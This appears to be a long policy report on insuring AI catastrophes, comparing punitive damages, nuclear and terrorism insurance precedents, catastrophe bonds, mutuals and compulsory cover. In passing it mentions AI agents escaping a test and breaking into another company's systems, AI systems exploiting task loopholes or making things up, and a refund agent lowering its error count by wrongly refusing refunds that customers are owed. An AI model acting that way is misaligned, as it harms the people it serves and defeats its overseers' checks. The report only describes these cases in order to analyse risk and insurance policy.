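The law professor Gabriel Weil wants courts to use punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim, to make developers pay for disasters that nearly happened. Suppose a flaw in a developer's safeguards creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer could never pay for the disaster itself. The flaw also has a 5% chance each year of causing a smaller incident that costs its victims $50 million.

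With ordinary damages, a 5% annual chance of a smaller incident that causes $50 million in harm means the developer expects to pay $2.5 million a year. If a court adds $2 billion in punitive damages to each smaller incident, the expected payment rises by $100 million a year, which equals the expected annual harm from the disaster. A safeguard that costs $20 million a year and halves both risks would reduce the developer's expected annual payments by only $1.25 million under ordinary damages, but by about $51 million under Weil's approach.

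A developer without the assets to pay a $2 billion award could ignore the threat of one, so Weil also favours compulsory insurance. Compulsory insurance is hard to combine with punitive damages in states such as California, which doesn't let insurers pay them. Trout and colleagues note that other scholars would limit or ban punitive damages to make liability easier to insure.

The court would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If it estimated 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the punitive damages would be $20 billion. And the developer could save the same $51 million by halving the smaller incidents, for example by catching them before they reach an outside company, without making the disaster less likely.

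### How well insurers judged nuclear accidents

Insurers have covered nuclear power stations since the 1950s with very little claims data. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that their premiums in 1981 implied that a reactor had about a 1 in 400 chance of a serious accident each year. The latest government-commissioned study at the time had estimated 1 in 20,000. The article cites a later analysis of accident records as evidence that the insurers were closer to the truth.

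The original source, Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981), in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, worked backwards from what insurers charged. One kind of property policy cost up to $1.75 million a year and paid up to $300 million:

1. Expenses took 30% of the premium, leaving $1,225,000 for claims.
2. The researchers assumed that 75% of claims money would go on accidents that used up the whole limit. That is about $919,000.
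3. Dividing $919,000 by $300 million gives a 0.31% chance of such an accident each year, or about 1 in 327.

The cheapest policy, at $1 million, gives 1 in 571. After adjusting for investment income and refunds, and doing a similar calculation for liability insurance, the researchers estimated about 1 in 400, with a range of 1 in 750 to 1 in 200.

These premiums can't show that insurers foresaw the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, because it had happened two years earlier. The two estimates also concern different events, since the insurers' figure is for accidents that lead to very large claims and the government's is for a melted reactor core. Chernick and colleagues call the results "not strictly comparable".

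Wood's *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* offers a fairer test using premiums from 1973. Insurers then charged $1,625 for each $1 million of liability cover between $20 million and $40 million. After expenses, about $940 was left for claims, which implies a 1 in 1,060 chance of an accident that large. Three Mile Island led to $25 million in damage claims after American reactors had run for about 500 reactor-years. The government study had implied one accident this costly every 33,000 reactor-years, so its estimate was off by a factor of 66, compared with a factor of about two for the insurers.

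One accident is still weak evidence of the true rate. Chernick and colleagues counted one in 517 reactor-years, which is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 93 to 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (a 95% interval). The government's estimate is only just within that range. American reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another meltdown, whereas a constant rate of 1 in 400 would have produced about ten. Either 1 in 400 was too high a rate for meltdowns or reactors became safer.

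The nuclear case gives some reason to listen to people who lose money when they underestimate a risk, but much less reason to think they could price an AI catastrophe. Reactors resemble one another, and a reactor-year is a natural unit of exposure. AI has no such unit, and developers replace their models within months. Nuclear premiums also can't be used to estimate losses above the insurers' limits, which for liability was $95 million in 1973.

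Wood also notes that the calculation assumes insurers earn no unusual profit and charge nothing extra for bearing risk. If insurers charged 6% to 10% of the limit for AI catastrophe cover and kept 30% of the premium for expenses, the same method would imply a disaster that uses up the whole policy every 14 to 24 years. Much of that price would probably reflect uncertainty and the cost of capital.

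Insurers seem to do better with dangers they have at least considered. Life insurers had planned for epidemics and came through Covid-19 fairly well. Cyber insurers hadn't considered millions of people suddenly working from home, and criminals took advantage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* also credits cyber insurers with pricing catastrophic attacks well, because claims were only 32.4% of premiums in 2017, the year of the NotPetya attack. NotPetya cost insurers about $3 billion, and a profitable year with a loss of that size doesn't show whether they charged enough to cover one ten times larger.

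### The collapse of terrorism cover

Before 11 September 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, about 40% of the roughly $80 billion in total damage. Insurers had never excluded the risk, so this silent coverage worked well as compensation for policyholders.

Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers covered terrorism at no extra charge, which gave property owners no financial reason to reduce the risk. Afterwards, insurers excluded terrorism or charged far more for it, and the price of each dollar of cover for O'Hare Airport in Chicago rose more than 275-fold. Building owners and airlines could no longer meet the insurance conditions in their loans. Major construction projects stopped and aircraft stayed on the ground until the government stepped in.

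Trout and colleagues fear the same sequence after an AI disaster, because most AI cover is also silent. They estimate that a disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the American economy several trillion dollars over five years if companies then stopped using AI and insurers withdrew. The estimate relies partly on cyberattack scenarios, so it is more useful as an illustration of what could happen than as a measurement of the losses. They want insurers to begin excluding catastrophic AI losses now, so that businesses and governments can prepare. But if a disaster comes after insurers exclude these losses and before anyone has arranged replacement cover, its victims will get less than the victims of 2001 did.

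Congress created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program in 2002 to share future losses with insurers, who then resumed selling terrorism cover. The government charges insurers nothing in advance. Trout and colleagues call the program a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard.

### The nuclear liability system

American electricity companies largely refused to build nuclear power stations until they could insure them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited their liability for an accident to $560 million. Private insurers covered $60 million of this, and the government covered the rest at low rates.

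Today private insurers provide about $500 million per nuclear accident. If that runs out, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, puts the maximum at $158 million for each of the 95 reactors in the scheme, or about $15 billion in total. A court can raise each share by up to 5%. Beyond that, Congress has committed itself only to deciding whether more relief is needed, although Trout and colleagues describe the government as paying the rest.

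This gives victims a large fund to claim from even if the company responsible is bankrupt. It also gives every owner a reason to worry about badly run reactors elsewhere, since an accident at any of them could cost it $158 million for each reactor it owns. But the limit on liability removes the financial reason to prevent damage above about $15.5 billion. Wood criticised the original law for assuming that owners would be just as careful whatever they stood to lose, and noted that inflation had eroded the value of the $560 million. Reitze and Rowe (1987) thought the system gave "only the illusion of coverage". They wanted the electricity industry to create its own compensation fund if insurers wouldn't offer enough coverage.

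### Four ways to cover an AI catastrophe

Trout and colleagues imagine layered insurance for AI, in which private insurers pay the first losses and the government pays the last. The table compares four possible parts of this arrangement.

| Instrument | How it works | What triggers payment | Who pays | Chief objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual insurer | AI developers insure one another | A member becomes liable for a covered disaster | All the members | There are too few members to share a huge loss |
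| Catastrophe bond | Investors put up money in advance and earn interest on it | An event that the bond's terms define | The investors | The event is hard to define and may come with a market crash |
| Compulsory cover | The law requires developers to hold a large policy | A developer becomes liable for a disaster on a set list | An insurer, out of developers' premiums and its own capital | Insurers may refuse to sell it or be unable to price it |
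| Government backstop | The state covers losses above a fixed amount | Losses exceed the private cover | Taxpayers, unless developers pay a fee | Developers may take less care |

### A mutual owned by AI developers

A mutual can raise some of the money for a disaster after it happens. Chernick and colleagues describe two nuclear mutuals that could demand further payments from their members after an accident, one up to 14 times the annual premium and the other, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, up to five times. Members therefore had good reason to care how the others ran their reactors. Trout and colleagues say Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which still exists, played an important part in the industry's self-regulation.

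An AI mutual could borrow engineers from its members, who know far more about the risks than outside insurers. It could also pay for safety research that benefits all members but none would fund alone. It would return any surplus to members, so its premiums should be lower than a commercial insurer's.

Raising the money would be much harder for AI developers than for nuclear plant owners. Five developers would have to pay $3 billion each to raise the $15 billion that the owners of 95 reactors can raise at $158 million per reactor. If the disaster bankrupted the developer responsible, the other four would owe $3.75 billion each, possibly just as frightened customers were leaving them too. The members would also be fierce competitors, with reason to hide their methods and mistakes from one another. And an American mutual would have no power over Chinese developers, whose accidents could harm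 the whole industry's reputation.

### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already use catastrophe bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors hand over money, which a separate company holds in safe assets, and receive a high rate of interest. If the disaster happens, they lose some or all of the money. Otherwise they get it back when the bond ends.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers issue such bonds. Each developer would pay a basic rate plus a surcharge tied to a new index of its safety practices. The proposal assumes that investors expect to lose 2% of their money a year and want four to six times that amount on top:

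yearly cost = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% of the cover

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover. The proposal's goal is $3 billion to $5 billion within years, which is still well below what Trout and colleagues think private insurers could bear. The cover is also expensive, at five to seven times the expected loss, compared with about three times for the travel company's highest quote.

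A rival proposal targets misbehaviour by today's AI systems, such as exploiting loopholes in a task or persistently making things up. Each developer would write its own definition of the event that triggers a bond's payout. Independent auditors would assess the system and the definition, and investors would demand more interest if either looked bad. This avoids a fixed list of dangers that would soon go out of date. But buyers would have to compare bonds that cover different things, whereas a common safety index would at least rank developers on the same scale.

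**Defining the trigger** is difficult under either proposal. AI Frontiers discusses a court award, a measurable event, total losses across the industry, and combinations of these. Suppose a bond paid out whenever a developer's AI agents escaped a test and entered another company's systems. Investors in OpenAI's bond would have lost their money over the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, which caused no reported damage. A bond triggered by a court award would have paid nothing by early December. A third bond could require that agents enter the systems of at least 50 organisations and that independent assessors confirm $1 billion of losses within 90 days. It would not have paid out for July's break-in, but it also would not pay out for an attack that caused $5 billion of losses at a single hospital network.

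As a compromise, AI Frontiers suggests moving the money into escrow when a measurable failure occurs and releasing it once a court finds liability. This would keep the money safe during the case, but victims would still have to wait for the verdict.

**A market crash** could accompany an AI disaster. Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes rarely affect the stock market. A fund with $90 million in shares and $10 million in a catastrophe bond would lose 10% of its money if a hurricane wiped out the bond. It would lose 37% if an AI disaster wiped out the bond and also cut share prices by 30%. The fund would want much more interest for that risk, particularly because AI companies account for roughly three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT's launch, according to Trout and colleagues.

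The victims of that disaster should still be paid, because the money is already in safe assets. But developers who then tried to replace the bond would find few investors willing to buy. AI Frontiers suggests that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, but that only passes the loss to whoever takes the other side of the bet. The rival proposal's model of how investors would price the bonds leaves out what happens to the rest of an investor's wealth, so it can't be used to estimate how much this problem would add to the cost.

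AI Frontiers argues that a failure to sell the catastrophe bonds at a plausible price would suggest that the danger is greater than developers or regulators assume. It might equally mean that investors disliked the timing of the losses or didn't understand the contract. Trout and colleagues note that catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market, and that somebody would still have to do the costly work of assessing each developer before selling a bond.

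### Compulsory cover

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that a law requiring all AI companies to hold, say, $100 million of liability insurance would achieve little. Insurers would exclude catastrophes if the law let them, and the largest developers would insure themselves through captives.

It proposes a narrower and much stricter law. Only the few developers of the most advanced models would have to buy insurance, but each would need about $2 billion or more in cover for a set list of catastrophes. Insurers couldn't exclude attacks on infrastructure or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. A developer couldn't use its own captive insurer, and the insurer would need a high financial strength rating.

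Insurers probably wouldn't sell such large policies voluntarily, so the article proposes that governments encourage developers to form a mutual. If developers didn't form one, the government could force insurers to share the risk through a joint association, like the pool that insures American reactors. Developers would pay more under the association and probably get less help with safety, which gives them a reason to organise the mutual themselves.

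At an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. The real price would probably be higher, because insurers gave that range for smaller policies. Even $200 million is only about 1% of the revenue Anthropic reported for the first half of 2026, but a smaller developer might have to stop work unless the amount of cover required grew with its activity.

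Legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers could tell careful developers from careless ones, because insurers have struggled to make similar distinctions in cyber insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* accepts that this is a serious problem but argues that insurers could still charge more to companies that operate on a larger scale or in riskier sectors. That would discourage the most widespread use of risky models, but it wouldn't reward developers for making their models safer. Insurers could partly make up for this by refusing to cover developers that lack particular safeguards.

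The $2 billion would pay for only 0.4% of a $500 billion disaster. Its main purpose would be to give an insurer a large enough stake that it would investigate developers closely before anything went wrong.

### A government backstop

The government will probably end up paying for much of a very large disaster, whatever it says beforehand, because few governments could refuse to help. Trout and colleagues argue that it should therefore agree the terms in advance and ask for something in return. It could require developers to meet security standards, publish more about their systems and help pay for the cover. It could also give insurers summary results from classified tests of whether a model helps people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. No private evaluator could produce these results.

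A fee that rises with risk would encourage developers to take care, but the government would need to know the risk to set it. Suppose the government covers losses between $15 billion and $500 billion, and the only possible disaster costs the full $500 billion. If the chance of that disaster is 1 in 1,000 a year, the fair fee is $485 million a year for the whole industry. If it is 1 in 10,000, the fair fee is $48.5 million. A government that charged the lower fee when the higher one was right would subsidize developers by more than $400 million a year, and decades without a claim might not reveal the mistake.

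## Whether pricing makes AI safer

Life insurers charge a 70-year-old far more than a 30-year-old. The price reflects the risk, but nobody gets younger to save money. An accurate premium for an AI system could likewise leave the system exactly as dangerous as before. For the premium to reduce harm, four things have to be true:

1. The safer choice lowers the price.
2. The saving is larger than the cost of the safer choice.
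3. The person who makes the choice sees the saving.
4. The measured improvement is real.

Suppose a safeguard costs the travel company $60,000 a year and halves the number of wrong promises its refund agent makes. If the company's risk is independent of other policyholders' risks and the insurer retests the agent, the premium falls from $791,000 to $649,000, and the company comes out $82,000 ahead. But an insurer that sets premiums by revenue and industry would offer no reduction, and a safeguard costing $150,000 would cost more than the $142,000 it could save on the premium. If the customer service manager pays for the safeguard while the finance department pays the premium, none of the saving reaches the manager's budget.

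The improvement may also not be real, because the agent could make fewer wrong promises by refusing more refunds, including ones customers are owed. A test that counted only wrong promises would record an improvement, and the premium would fall while customers lost money.

Without insurance, the company would have bought the safeguard to avoid $100,000 a year in losses. A policy preserves that incentive only if it is priced well. Making AI safer than it would be without insurance is harder, and researchers disagree about whether insurers can do it.

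### The case against

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to repeat the history of cyber insurance, which they think did little to make companies more secure.

Schwarcz and Wolff first point to the lack of data. American companies long had to report breaches of personal data but few other cyberattacks, so early cyber policies covered little except data breaches. Insurers later built up their own claims records, but attackers kept changing their methods. In 2019 and 2020 an unexpected wave of ransomware claims led insurers to double or triple many customers' premiums. Companies can likewise keep many AI failures secret, and the victim of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used AI to write the malware. They make an exception for driverless cars, whose crashes are public and may be frequent enough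 to support a reliable model. A refund agent is arguably another partial exception, because an insurer can test it and ask for its payment records.

Even if insurers had the data, they would still need to inspect their customers. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that a company can truthfully say it uses multi-factor authentication and still have forgotten to enable it for some old accounts. A proper inspection would catch this, but it costs money, and brokers and customers press for something quicker. Most cyber insurers therefore set premiums mainly by revenue and industry, so customers learn that better security won't lower their premiums.

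This problem is worse for small policies. Checking 3,000 of the refund agent's conversations costs $4,000 in staff time, which is about 1% of a $455,000 premium but 80% of a $5,000 one. Competition also discourages insurers from helping customers make their AI safer. If an insurer pays to make the travel company's agent safer, a rival that paid nothing for the work can offer the company a lower premium the following year.

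Insurers need to know what to look for when they inspect a customer. Cyber insurers ask for firewalls, encryption and similar controls, often without good evidence about which work best. Their claims files don't always show what protection the victim had. Schwarcz and Wolff find even less agreement about how to make AI systems safe. They add that insurers are wary of selling large policies because they fear a catastrophe affecting many customers, and that some companies may then ignore such risks altogether.

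Their most troubling argument is that an insurer can save money by reducing its policyholders' liability without reducing harm. Suppose a lawyer could rewrite the refund agent's disclaimers for $10,000 so that only half as many misled customers had a valid claim. The insurer's everyday claims would fall by $100,000, as they would with the $60,000 safeguard. The insurer would prefer the lawyer because the rewrite is cheaper, even though just as many customers would be misled.

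Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that governments should require companies to report AI incidents and to audit and test their systems. They concede that regulators, too, will struggle to decide which safeguards to require.

### Trout's reply

Cristian Trout of AIUC gives the fullest reply in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, research that other organisations funded.

According to the article, insurance can't improve the decisions of a company that already bears the full cost of its accidents and judges the risk correctly; it can only add moral hazard. Insurance can reduce harm only if the company was already taking too little care, and only if the insurer's efforts add more care than moral hazard removes. The invented figures below show how either effect could be larger.

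| Yearly spending on safety | Developer that could cause a catastrophe | Travel company with refund errors |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | $100 million | $100,000 |
| Without insurance | $40 million | $90,000 |
| With insurance, if the insurer does nothing | $30 million | $60,000 |
| With insurance, after the insurer's efforts | $70 million | $80,000 |
| Net effect of insurance | $30 million more | $10,000 less |

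Developers have several reasons to spend too little on safety. A developer that couldn't pay for the damage from a disaster has less reason to prevent one. Each developer pays the full cost of its safety research, but competitors share the benefit. Developers are also racing for market share, and the one most willing to race ahead probably underestimates the danger the most.

According to the article, insurance is likely to help most with rare disasters that hurt outsiders. Customers who know that a product is dangerous can buy a different one, which gives its maker a reason to improve it even without insurance, but outsiders have no such choice. Refund errors mostly hurt the travel company's own customers, so insurance adds less incentive to prevent them.

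Specialist insurers and mutuals have the best records of reducing risk. Insurers inspect large customers more closely, and people in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of attention. Insurers do badly with harm that takes decades to appear, such as asbestos poisoning, because they cannot adjust premiums in time and the company responsible may no longer exist.

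An insurer with a monopoly can invest in safety without losing the benefit to rivals, but under negligence law it may prefer low standards. Courts often judge whether a company was careless by comparing it with others in its industry. If one travel company adopts a better safeguard, the others can start to look careless, which can lead to more claims against the monopolist because it insures them all. Strict liability removes this problem because companies are liable whether or not they were careless.

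Trout cites American workplaces as a precedent. From the 1910s, the law clearly made employers responsible for injuries. Insurers then sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machinery also improved in those years, so the decline wasn't all due to insurers.

On the shortage of data, Trout replies that stress-testing an AI system is cheap compared with testing a nuclear power station. Cyber insurers also now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying only on yearly questionnaires. Insurers that can't price a safeguard can still require it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits cyber insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. But Trout and colleagues say competition weakened insurers' ability to demand such controls, and they suspect requiring them earlier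 could have reduced the ransomware surge of 2020 and 2021.

The two sides are closer than the titles of their articles suggest. Trout does not expect the market alone to produce the right kind of insurer for AI catastrophes, and so proposes compulsory cover and a mutual owned by developers. Schwarcz and Wolff describe what insurers will probably do, while Trout mostly describes what governments could get them to do.

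### Crude premiums as a tax on activity

A premium that rises with the scale of a company's AI use can discourage that use even if the premium doesn't depend on how careful the company is, much as a fuel tax discourages both good and bad drivers from driving. Trout thinks developers competing for market share release products too quickly and too widely, so reducing their activity could help.

Suppose the travel company pays its $455,000 premium per conversation, at about 45 cents each. Half of its conversations are simple questions, for which the agent saves only 30 cents compared with a web page, so the company would move these 500,000 conversations to the web page. If these conversations go wrong as often as the others, paid losses from everyday errors would fall from 50 a year to 25.

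But the expected loss is only 26 cents per conversation. The rest of the 45 cents pays for capital, expenses and profit, so the premium would also stop some uses that save more than their expected losses. And the premium discourages AI use only if it rises with that use. If the insurer charges by revenue, as many cyber insurers do, the company pays the same however many conversations its agent handles.

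### What cyber insurers' profits reveal

An insurer's loss ratio is its claims divided by its premiums. Insurers usually aim for 40% to 60%. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a study by Xiaoying Xie, Charles Lee and Martin Eling in which only about 5% of American cyber insurers had loss ratios above 100% between 2015 and 2017. Even the hardest-hit insurers rarely had ratios far above 130%, and they usually recovered within a year or two.

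Loss ratios rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, then returned to their earlier level. Trout attributes the rise to the sudden shift to home working during the pandemic. But Schwarcz and Wolff say the surge in ransomware claims began in 2019, and if they are right, the pandemic can't have started it.

Either way, the figures are better evidence about insurers' solvency than about their customers' security. Imagine an insurer with 1,000 customers who each pay $10,000. They suffer 60 attacks a year at $100,000 each, so its loss ratio is 60%. It could get that down to 40% in at least four ways:

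| What the insurer does | Premiums | Claims | Attacks on the original 1,000 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises premiums by half | $15 million | $6 million | 60 |
| Drops the 200 riskiest customers, who suffer 28 of the attacks | $8 million | $3.2 million | 60 |
| Pays only two-thirds of each loss | $10 million | $4 million | 60 |
| Helps customers prevent a third of attacks | $10 million | $4 million | 40 |

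An insurer may have a better loss ratio than its rivals because it chooses safer customers or charges more, neither of which makes anyone safer. Trout accepts that cyber insurers' profits come partly from exclusions and low limits, and are weak evidence that each customer pays the right price. According to Trout and colleagues, insurance pays only 28% of the losses in an average breach at an insured company, and between 1% and 10% of all cyber losses in the economy.

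To find out whether cyber insurance prevents attacks, researchers would need to count every incident at insured companies and at similar uninsured ones, including incidents that never led to a claim. They would also have to allow for the possibility that careful companies are more likely to buy insurance.

Research on how cyber insurers behave mostly supports the sceptics. In 2021, Shauhin Talesh and Bryan Cunningham found that big data and AI were changing how insurers advertise, select customers and set prices, but had a minimal and "largely symbolic" effect on insurers' behaviour. This is evidence that new tools alone don't make insurers act as safety inspectors, though they didn't measure how many attacks the insurers' customers suffered.

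### Evidence from drivers, polluters and doctors

Studies of car insurance have found that it can make drivers either less safe or safer. Trout cites work by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia that found strong evidence of moral hazard among insured drivers. A later study by Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman looked at drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to sign up, and those who did became 30% safer still. An insurer that looked only at the monitored group's low claims would have overestimated how much monitoring improved driving, because the group was safer to begin with.

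Monitored drivers meet all four conditions unusually well. The driver chooses how to drive, pays the premium and gets the discount, and the insurer measures the driving directly. At a company that uses an AI agent, the people who decide how the agent is used are usually not the ones who benefit from a lower premium.

Research on pollution fits Trout's theory. Insurance against small, frequent pollution seems to have made some companies less careful and others slightly more careful. For oil spills and leaking storage tanks, the studies Trout cites suggest that insurance reduced harm overall. Judson Boomhower's study of oil and gas drilling found that requiring companies to insure can improve outcomes where bankruptcy would otherwise protect them. These studies cover different countries, pollutants and laws, so accident severity may not explain the whole difference.

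The most encouraging precedent comes from anaesthesia. When malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, American anaesthetists and their insurers began pooling confidential claims to learn what was going wrong and used the results to develop safer practices. Insurers then offered discounts to doctors who adopted them. Patient deaths fell from about one in 10,000 in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, according to Trout and colleagues. Medicine and monitoring equipment also advanced over that period, so it is uncertain how much the project contributed.

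Insurers offered the discounts after the research, when they knew which practices to reward. Cyber insurers did much less of this research. Major insurers formed a partnership to share cyber data only in 2021, decades after the first cyber policies.

### A simulated market for AI insurance

*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) simulates an AI insurance market because there is so little real experience of one. The simulation has 300 companies in 11 industries, four AI vendors, four private insurers and an insurer of last resort. A language model makes each company's decisions about buying AI, changing vendor and taking out insurance.

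The researchers generated failures by having a real AI agent carry out 68,058 office tasks, such as tidying files and drafting emails, in a closed test environment. They converted its mistakes into financial losses with a fixed formula. They ran the market for 300 simulated days with and without insurance, and repeated the comparison three times with different random starting points.

| Average of three runs | Without insurance | With insurance |
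|---|---|---|
| Companies using AI at the end | 75.0% | 84.4% |
| Bankruptcies among 300 companies | 4.33 | 1.33 |
| Total capital at the end | $105.6 million | $107.7 million |
| AI losses left with companies | $4.64 million | $3.08 million |

The gain in AI use ranged from 5.9 to 13.4 percentage points across runs. Yuan and colleagues also checked that AI spread along the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies and that large companies tended to adopt it more than small ones. These patterns make the simulation more plausible, but quite different models of company behaviour could also produce them.

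The researchers built part of the result into the simulation's rules. In the runs without insurance, companies gave 20% less weight to their neighbours' use of AI when deciding whether to adopt it. Insurance reduced that discount and slightly lowered the score a company needed to adopt AI. The simulation therefore can't independently establish that insurance would make real companies more willing to use AI.

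The study provides even less evidence about safety. The AI agent's mistakes were the same in both versions, and the researchers held moral hazard constant, so insurance couldn't make companies more careless. Companies also couldn't lower their premiums by taking better precautions. But premiums depended on the AI vendor's risk, which gave companies some reason to choose a safer vendor.

Based on the accounts, insurance appears to have increased the total losses from AI. Insurers paid $4.7 million in claims, and companies bore another $3.08 million of comparable losses, for a total of $7.78 million. Without insurance, the total was $4.64 million, about 40% less. More companies used AI when they could insure it, and many started earlier. Productivity gains more than made up for the extra losses, and fewer companies went bankrupt.

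This effect is the opposite of Trout's tax on activity, and both could occur. A developer that was ignoring a possible catastrophe would cut back if the law made it pay a premium for that risk. A travel company that was too worried to use an AI agent might start using one because it could buy insurance.

### Side effects

**Box-ticking** is easy for everyone involved. Talesh found in 2015 that insurers covering employers against discrimination claims mostly coached them on avoiding lawsuits rather than creating a healthy workplace. An AI insurer could similarly ask for a written policy, a training course and a disclaimer, none of which would necessarily change what a company's AI agent tells customers.

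AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory insurance to avoid relying on certifiers whom developers choose and pay. An insurer has to pay when it misjudges a risk. But developers would also choose and pay their insurers, so an insurer that asks difficult questions could lose customers unless the law limits how easily developers can switch.

Trout reports that when cyber insurers' lawyers suppress an investigator's findings, they sometimes withhold them even from the company that was attacked, which then has less chance of fixing the fault.

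Pricing can also discourage companies from reporting incidents. If reporting a $2,000 refund dispute would raise the travel company's next premium by $3,000, the company would save money by paying the customer and not reporting the dispute. The insurer's records would then make the AI agent look safer than it is. Trout, Schwarcz and Wolff all support laws that make companies disclose more, although a law limited to severe incidents wouldn't cover a $2,000 dispute.

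Small companies may get little benefit from the safety checks they pay for. Insurers rarely study a small customer in detail, so a careful small company is likely to pay the average price for its size and industry. Trout also warns that if the largest AI developers rely on captives, smaller competitors would have to pay very high premiums for catastrophe cover or go without it.

**Direct regulation** could lose support if politicians believe insurers are already dealing with the problem. Schwarcz and Wolff think this happened with cybersecurity. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security held a meeting of experts on how to expand cyber insurance, because it believed insurers would spread good security practices. Congress did not pass a law requiring critical infrastructure companies to report cyber incidents until 2022. Other things may have caused the delay, but the government could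 have spent those ten years collecting the data that insurers lacked.

Trout calls the worry "very warranted" but argues that private and public rules can strengthen each other. For example, American car insurers campaigned for compulsory airbags. Insurers might also lobby against stricter liability, since it would raise their customers' claims, but Trout cites a study that found surprisingly little sign that insurers influenced the tort reforms of the 1970s and 1980s.

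Airbags were a specific safeguard that insurers already wanted every car to have. CSIS observes that with AI, insurers are mostly excluding the risk from coverage instead of setting standards, so a government could wait a long time for them to produce a tested list of safeguards.
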